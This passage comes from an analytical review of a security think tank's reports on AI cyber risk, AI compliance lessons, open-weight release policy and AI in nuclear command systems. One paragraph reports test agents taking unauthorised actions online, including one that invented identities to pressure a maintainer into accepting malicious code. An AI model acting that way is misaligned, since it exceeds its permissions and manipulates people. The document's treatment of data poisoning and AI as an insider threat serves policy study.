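IST's judgement about new abilities, which put autonomous attack agents on a watch list of future concerns, was soon outdated. Eighteen months later, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model because it could discover and exploit unknown software flaws, and developers have regularly introduced models with similar capabilities since then, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. The claim that defenders have the edge could still hold, but it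 now depends more on how fast they fix flaws. CSET's *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious than IST's study. It finds that AI will help each side in many ways, that there is no single answer about which gains more, and that defenders can take several steps to improve their odds.

### Lessons from other industries

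Besides criminals, organizations such as hospitals and banks can cause harm with AI, by breaking rules they meant to follow. IST's next two reports addressed this problem. For *Navigating AI Compliance*, Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024) examined eleven failures in other industries, including the Chernobyl disaster, the collapse of Lehman Brothers and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They also interviewed more than 20 experts and held two closed meetings.

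IST sorted compliance failures into three kinds, which can overlap. In an institutional failure, leaders do not create the culture, policies or structure that compliance requires. In a procedural failure, an organisation has suitable policies, but its procedures and training do not match them. In a performance failure, an employee does not follow the process or an automated system does not work as intended.

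One of the cases is the Titan, a submersible that imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its builder, OceanGate, had never submitted it to the standard outside safety review and had allegedly disregarded warnings about its design. Tkeshelashvili and Saade concluded that AI developers should have independent experts examine their most advanced models, because outsiders may find failures that the builder has missed or prefers to ignore.

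The Institute for Security and Technology's second report, published in March 2025, uses such lessons to propose 39 measures, 22 on technology and 17 on policy. Measure 36, which fits the Titan case closely, is a periodic independent review of a model's safety, security and performance, possibly with a risk assessment before deployment. Others include staff training, a way to report incidents, limits on how many requests a user can make, human approval of sensitive actions, and a plan for shutting a system down. The institute also tried to persuade companies that compliance pays, pointing out that four fines under the EU's data protection law in December 2024 came to about a quarter of a billion euros.

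These measures suit open-weight models better than the measures against malicious use do. Nineteen are for builders alone, but the other 20 are also for organisations that use AI. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can log every output, require a doctor's approval and switch the model off, whether or not the developer knows the hospital is using it. These safeguards depend on the user wanting them to work, so they would be useless against a fraud gang.

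The historical evidence for the measures is weaker than one might expect from the number of cases. Tkeshelashvili and Saade looked only at failures, so they could not show that organisations with outside reviews or better training failed less often. Some of the cases, such as the frauds at Theranos and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, involved deliberate deception, which an internal compliance team might not have prevented. The lesson about outside review is the most convincing, because such review does not rely on the honesty of the people being reviewed.

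The influence of these reports on what companies do would also be hard to trace. Red teaming and rewards for finding flaws were already common practice, and IST drew on existing rules and standards, including the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that follows the measures may well have taken them from those sources rather than from IST.

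In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a letter to NIST dated 14 March 2025, IST's Steve Kelly commented on the agency's draft voluntary guidelines. IST wanted NIST to adopt its own seven stages in place of a less detailed scheme with overlapping stages. It also proposed a new practice in which developers would study the misuse they had caught and missed, then improve their methods. The developer of an open-weight model would miss most misuse and seldom find out about it.

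The letter's most far-sighted suggestion was that NIST treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, like an employee who abuses authorised access. IST called this an underdeveloped research area. In August 2026 Nextgov reported that agents built on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs by AISI. One agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it.

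### Deciding what to release

If safeguards often fail after release, a developer or government can instead decide which models are safe enough to release. Kangeter's measures include no threshold above which a developer should keep the weights private. The March 2025 compliance report proposes requiring exceptionally capable models to pass safety tests before deployment, but it does not set a stricter test for open models.

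Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose such a system. AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology to set thresholds for particular dangers, and developers would have to show that a model stayed below them. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they apply for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could use it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

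The proposal addresses the main weakness of Kangeter's approach, but weights released only to approved researchers can still leak, as LLaMA's did. Sandboxes are safer for the most dangerous models, but they are a form of controlled access rather than openness and would not satisfy researchers who need the weights.

A threshold also achieves little if only some developers respect it. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a closed model that the company had flagged as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek's R1, an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks after an update in May 2025. The comparison shows that one company's caution cannot stop another from releasing a model with comparable general ability. It doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure the ability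 to help build weapons.

The US government moved in the other direction in 2026. A June executive order told national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, and the resulting voluntary programme let the government test a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. On 4 August the White House told leading technology companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models (Nextgov; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that open models might still face review later if their abilities advanced sharply.

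The administration had a strategic reason to favour open models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the same day that it wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. Chinese companies were already offering capable open models at low cost, and American developers who faced extra delays might lose users to them.

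As a safety policy, however, the exemption was backwards, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The White House may have come to a similar view. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that by 13 August it was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models into the programme.

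## AI in nuclear command, control and communications

IST began by studying nuclear command systems as a whole, with AI as one of several new technologies. In January 2019, IST, the Nautilus Institute (a security research group) and Stanford's Preventive Defense Project hosted fifty specialists at Stanford University for two days. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) reported in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that nine states had nuclear weapons and fourteen had NC3 systems, with no common performance standards and little understanding of how the systems would interact in a crisis. Participants thought AI might make these systems more stable in some respects and expose them to new failures in others. Several of their remedies did not involve AI, such as exchanging data between states and collecting past errors in a "worst practice guide".

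Later that year, *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019) responded to Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had argued that Russian and Chinese weapons left American leaders so little time that the country needed a "dead hand", an automated system that could order a nuclear response. The paper argued that AI was already part of NC3 and that the useful question was which parts could incorporate more of it, and at what risk.

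They tried to count those parts, using public sources to identify 99 of the systems that make up American NC3. After interviewing experts, they judged about 39% of the 99 to be plausible candidates for deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Many of these candidates handle signals and communications. They concluded that more than 93 systems might eventually use deep learning, but that figure appears to rest on the highest estimate of the total, 240. The lowest, 107, would give about 42. Both figures depend on the secret systems resembling the public ones. None of the designers they had spoken to planned to use deep learning in these systems.

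### How AI could destabilise a crisis

The February 2023 report for the State Department examined what happens when an adversary knows about the AI in a nuclear command system and tries to exploit it. After round tables and two workshops, Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise in which policy specialists and AI researchers advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The exercise introduced AI first in sensors, then in a combined data stream, then in decision-support software, and finally in targeting. During the exercise, rivals matched these systems and attacked them.

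The institute's work describes dangers that build on one another. A warning model may fail when it meets events unlike those in its training data, and an analyst who sees only its output may not notice. An adversary can also cause such failures by corrupting the data, which is known as data poisoning. Even suspected tampering is dangerous, because leaders may ignore a correct warning, and commanders who doubt their communications may want to use their weapons before they lose them. Automation can also leave less time to discover a mistake. Participants feared a "flash war", in which two states' AI systems react to each other as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. States that fear falling behind may skip the testing that would reveal these faults.

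Players in the exercise trusted human sources more than machines, but worried that leaders would trust machines too much. They readily accepted a fictional program for limiting casualties, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Some wanted to leave unproven systems running during the crisis to measure their accuracy, without relying on them. This is risky because somebody under pressure may act on a warning meant as a test. The findings come from a single exercise, and Wehsener and colleagues thought that decision makers without AI researchers in the room would probably have behaved very differently.

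### Twelve measures to build confidence

Wehsener and colleagues saw little prospect of an arms control treaty on AI. Older treaties were collapsing, states did not yet know what they would gain or lose by limiting the technology, and it was unclear whether a treaty should govern the technology or its uses. They instead proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reduce the chance of misreading each other. Most of these measures can start small, for example with an official's public statement, and grow into an agreement among many states.

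The report explains most of the measures through problems that came up in its discussions. It only implies the reasons for a few others, notably limits in contested areas, emergency teams and attribution centres.

| Measure | Reason |
|---|---|
| Say how a state uses AI in NC3 and delivery systems, or agree limits | Unclear red lines could be highly destabilising |
| Limit AI systems in contested areas | An error there could start a fight |
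| Agree standards for testing and safety | States in a race may skip tests, and common tests let them compare results |
| Explain what counts as responsible use | States may understand the risks differently |
| Set norms for how people work with AI, such as a human in the loop | Leaders may overestimate a machine's accuracy |
| Cooperate against data poisoning | Corrupted data can hide an attack or invent one |
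| Set up hotlines and joint data centres | Leaders need to check whether an incident was an accident |
| Create emergency teams for AI incidents | Diagnosing a fault quickly takes technical experts |
| Create centres to attribute cyberattacks on AI | A state may blame the wrong attacker |
| Bring companies and their researchers into the talks | Private companies drive much of the technology |
| Teach policymakers about AI | Many could not tell how to evaluate the systems |
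| Exchange doctrines and definitions | The same words can mean different things to each side |

### What the subsystems do

By 2025 IST had narrowed its attention to three parts of NC3. Mishra told the Institute for Security and Technology in an interview that these were the parts likely to see the most AI and to create the most risk. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the July primer, describe them as a cycle in which each part feeds the next:

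- Strategic warning detects a possible attack. Infrared satellites look for the heat of a launch, radars track the missile, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. AI might combine these data faster, tell warheads from decoys and reduce false alarms.
- Decision support turns the warnings into a picture that leaders can use. Software already calculates where a missile will land and when, and communications equipment carries the resulting orders to submarines, bombers and missile silos. AI might suggest courses of action or find a working route for messages during an attack.
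- Adaptive targeting revises the list of targets as intelligence changes. AI might keep generating and ranking new strike options, which officers would review before anyone carried them out.

The primer explains clearly what the equipment does but is less reliable on how much AI is in it, because much of NC3 is secret and a good deal of the account is inferred from public documents. The primer calls it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. But those projects involved research and tests of the models, which is very different from running one in a command system.

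In the September primer, Mishra and Reiner try to separate "novel" AI from the automation that nuclear forces have used for decades. They class most existing tools as automation. These are narrow programs, often following fixed rules, for jobs such as recognising a launch or predicting when equipment will fail. One of the more advanced is Pathfinder, which combines data from over 300 sensors for the command that watches North American airspace. They describe novel AI as more general, able to plan, reason and carry out long tasks, sometimes as a team of specialised agents. They deliberately leave out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

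Fixed rules make a system easier to check because the same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace the reason. The primer blurs the distinction between fixed-rule systems and those that learn when it describes expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement, as both deterministic and able to improve with experience. A program that changes as it learns may respond differently to the same radar track next year, so the military would have to keep testing it.

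### The workshop of April 2025

IST wrote both primers for a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025. About sixty people attended, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). They included serving officials responsible for NC3, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, and a former head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The organisers asked how new AI in NC3 would change deterrence and stability between nuclear states over the next five years.

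Participants worked through four imagined worlds, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes:

- AI Stability Zone: states use AI widely in NC3 but follow strong common rules, which they adopted after AI errors nearly caused nuclear disasters.
- AI Arms Race: states use AI widely without common rules or safety standards.
- Human-Controlled Stability: states keep AI to supporting jobs such as logistics and maintenance.
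- Asymmetric Instability: the United States and China are cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea are not.

For each world, they discussed what would have to happen for it to arise, what could go wrong in each subsystem and which safeguards would help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) concludes that stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions; that policymakers, soldiers and engineers urgently need war games designed for AI in NC3; and that no existing framework credibly certifies or verifies AI in military systems.

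The first conclusion depends heavily on the design of the exercise. Human control and agreed restraint were present in both stable worlds and absent from both unstable ones, and participants were told not to "fight the scenario". The workshop therefore could not test whether human control produces stability, only explore what human control would require. The other two conclusions are stronger because they concern gaps that participants were well placed to know about.

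Reiner also reported that NC3 operators distrusted the quality of the data and did not want powerful new tools, but expected AI to "seep into" many of their systems anyway.

### Faster adoption or stricter limits

IST judges AI one subsystem at a time, which puts it between two other camps. The camp that wants faster adoption sees the most promise in planning. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that the US military should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, since strategists must anticipate an enemy's response to events with almost no precedent. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI is useful for mapping the paths a conflict might take because it could examine millions of them, and that it should not be judged on whether it predicts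 the one that happens.

This is a good argument for using AI in peacetime, when planners can take weeks to question an odd result, but it is much weaker in a crisis. Mishra and Reiner mention that AI might also analyse troop movements and supply lines to predict threats before they emerge, a more ambitious use drawn from Saltini's 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, a European security group. There is no record of past nuclear wars to check such a prediction against, and a state that believes such a prediction may strike first.

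The case for stricter limits rests on that lack of evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no US guidance for deciding where AI belongs in NC3. It recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive functions, such as launch authority, and comparing each proposed use of AI with simpler upgrades or changes in doctrine. Since much of the American system was too old to run modern AI, the participants thought the government still had time to set rules.

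The federation has also published a less sceptical view. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) argues that modernisation must include AI, in ways that make the system more resilient and keep people in control.

The two institutes also disagree about early warning. The federation's participants counted it among the lower-stakes uses, while Mishra named it as one of the three riskiest. Much of the difference comes from the type of AI each had in mind. The federation's report described older software that merges data from several sources, and its participants grew more worried when they considered generative AI. A rating for a subsystem therefore means little unless it specifies the type of AI, much as Brammer's ratings for access needed to account for a model's capability.

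### More time or less

Supporters of AI in NC3 often say it would give leaders more time to decide. If software assesses a warning in one minute instead of five, a president gains four minutes to consult advisers and look for mistakes. Participants in IST's 2023 project said AI in NC3 must lengthen the time for decisions, so that people can check for false alarms and deception before doing anything irreversible.

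The four minutes gained may not last. The Federation of American Scientists' participants warned that quick analysis encourages quick decisions and speeds up the conflict. If an adversary also plans faster, or commanders start to expect an answer sooner, the deadline comes sooner and the gain disappears. STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" is consistent with either keeping the extra time or losing it.

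Whether a state uses the extra minutes to wait for better information depends largely on how much it fears losing its weapons. A government confident that its submarines would survive a first strike can wait, while one that expects to be disarmed has a reason to act on the first warning.

This also suggests a way to gain time without AI. The experts at Stanford in 2019 thought a thorough review of what NC3 is for would almost certainly put less emphasis on launching under attack, or firing before the enemy's missiles land. A president who no longer has to meet that deadline gains far more than a few minutes. The change would not suit a state whose weapons are vulnerable, and critics would say it weakens deterrence, but a proposal to use AI ought to improve on alternatives like this one.

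### What the person in the loop sees

American policy requires a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a decision before a machine acts on it. In a statement that Mishra, Reiner and Hays all quote, STRATCOM promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Under a law passed for the 2025 fiscal year, AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out such a decision.

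AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that there is little danger of removing the human from the launch decision, because no leader would hand over the power to launch and American voters would remove one who tried. The argument is persuasive about the final order, but it does not address the earlier steps, in which AI may determine which of thousands of signals reach the leader and how urgent they look. Brammer's category of "taking the human out of the loop" would not cover this case, because a person still approves everything.

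An illustration, which does not come from IST, shows how hard it is to judge a warning system's alarms. Suppose a system examines 10,000 harmless events a year, such as satellite launches and forest fires, and mistakes 0.1% of them for an attack. It would raise ten false alarms a year despite being right about 99.9% of harmless events. If a real attack came once a century and the system always caught it, there would be about a thousand false alarms for every true one. An officer who thinks of the system as 99.9% accurate will believe an alarm far too readily, while one who has seen years of false alarms may dismiss the real attack.

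The United States reduces this problem by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to detect a threat. If the second sensor made mistakes at the same rate as the first, but independently, both would be wrong together only about once a century. But if a single AI model interprets both sets of data, or two models are trained on the same flawed examples, mistakes in the two readings will tend to coincide. If the second sensor repeated a tenth of the first one's errors, the system would produce a confirmed false alarm every year. Reiner and Wehsener asked in 2019 what deep learning would mean for the two-sensor rule, and this is probably the most important unanswered question in IST's nuclear work.

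AI could also improve these figures by combining the data well enough to reject some of the ten false alarms before they reached anyone, which is the benefit Saltini and colleagues expect. The military would have to show that the model did this without missing real attacks, and it has very few real launches against its own territory to test the model on.

A technical expert in the 2023 exercise suggested distinguishing between AI that proposes a hypothesis, such as a possible launch, for people to check by other means, and AI that serves as the check itself. Technical participants generally found the first use easier to defend. It works only if the officer has evidence that did not pass through the same model and enough time and training to use it; otherwise, the officer is mostly confirming the model's output.

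### Promises that are hard to check

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) took the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. IST's 2023 report had already cited Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, as an official who publicly ruled out an American dead hand. By early 2025 all five major nuclear powers except Russia had made similar statements, though they had not agreed on what human control requires in practice.

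If a state promised only that a person would be involved in each decision, it could keep that promise by having an officer press a button to confirm an AI's choice.

Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a state can change its software overnight and would never let a rival examine its command system. Wehsener and colleagues suggested tracking the computing power that states and companies buy, and using zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove something about a program mathematically without revealing the program. Tracking purchases could show that a state has the means to train large models, but not what it does with them. A zero-knowledge proof might show that a particular model has passed a test, but not that the state uses that model in its command system, or that an officer looked at anything else before approving the model's advice.

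The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, therefore had reason to expect difficult dealings with China and Russia. It advised the United States to build its expertise on AI and nuclear weapons and to include AI in diplomacy about strategic risks. These steps, like several of IST's twelve measures, do not depend on verification. A hotline can help two states that distrust each other, and a government benefits from teaching its own officials about AI whatever its rivals do. Limits on AI in NC3 and promises to keep a human in the loop are much less useful if nobody can check them, although they give a government's own officers and engineers a rule to cite when someone proposes to break it.
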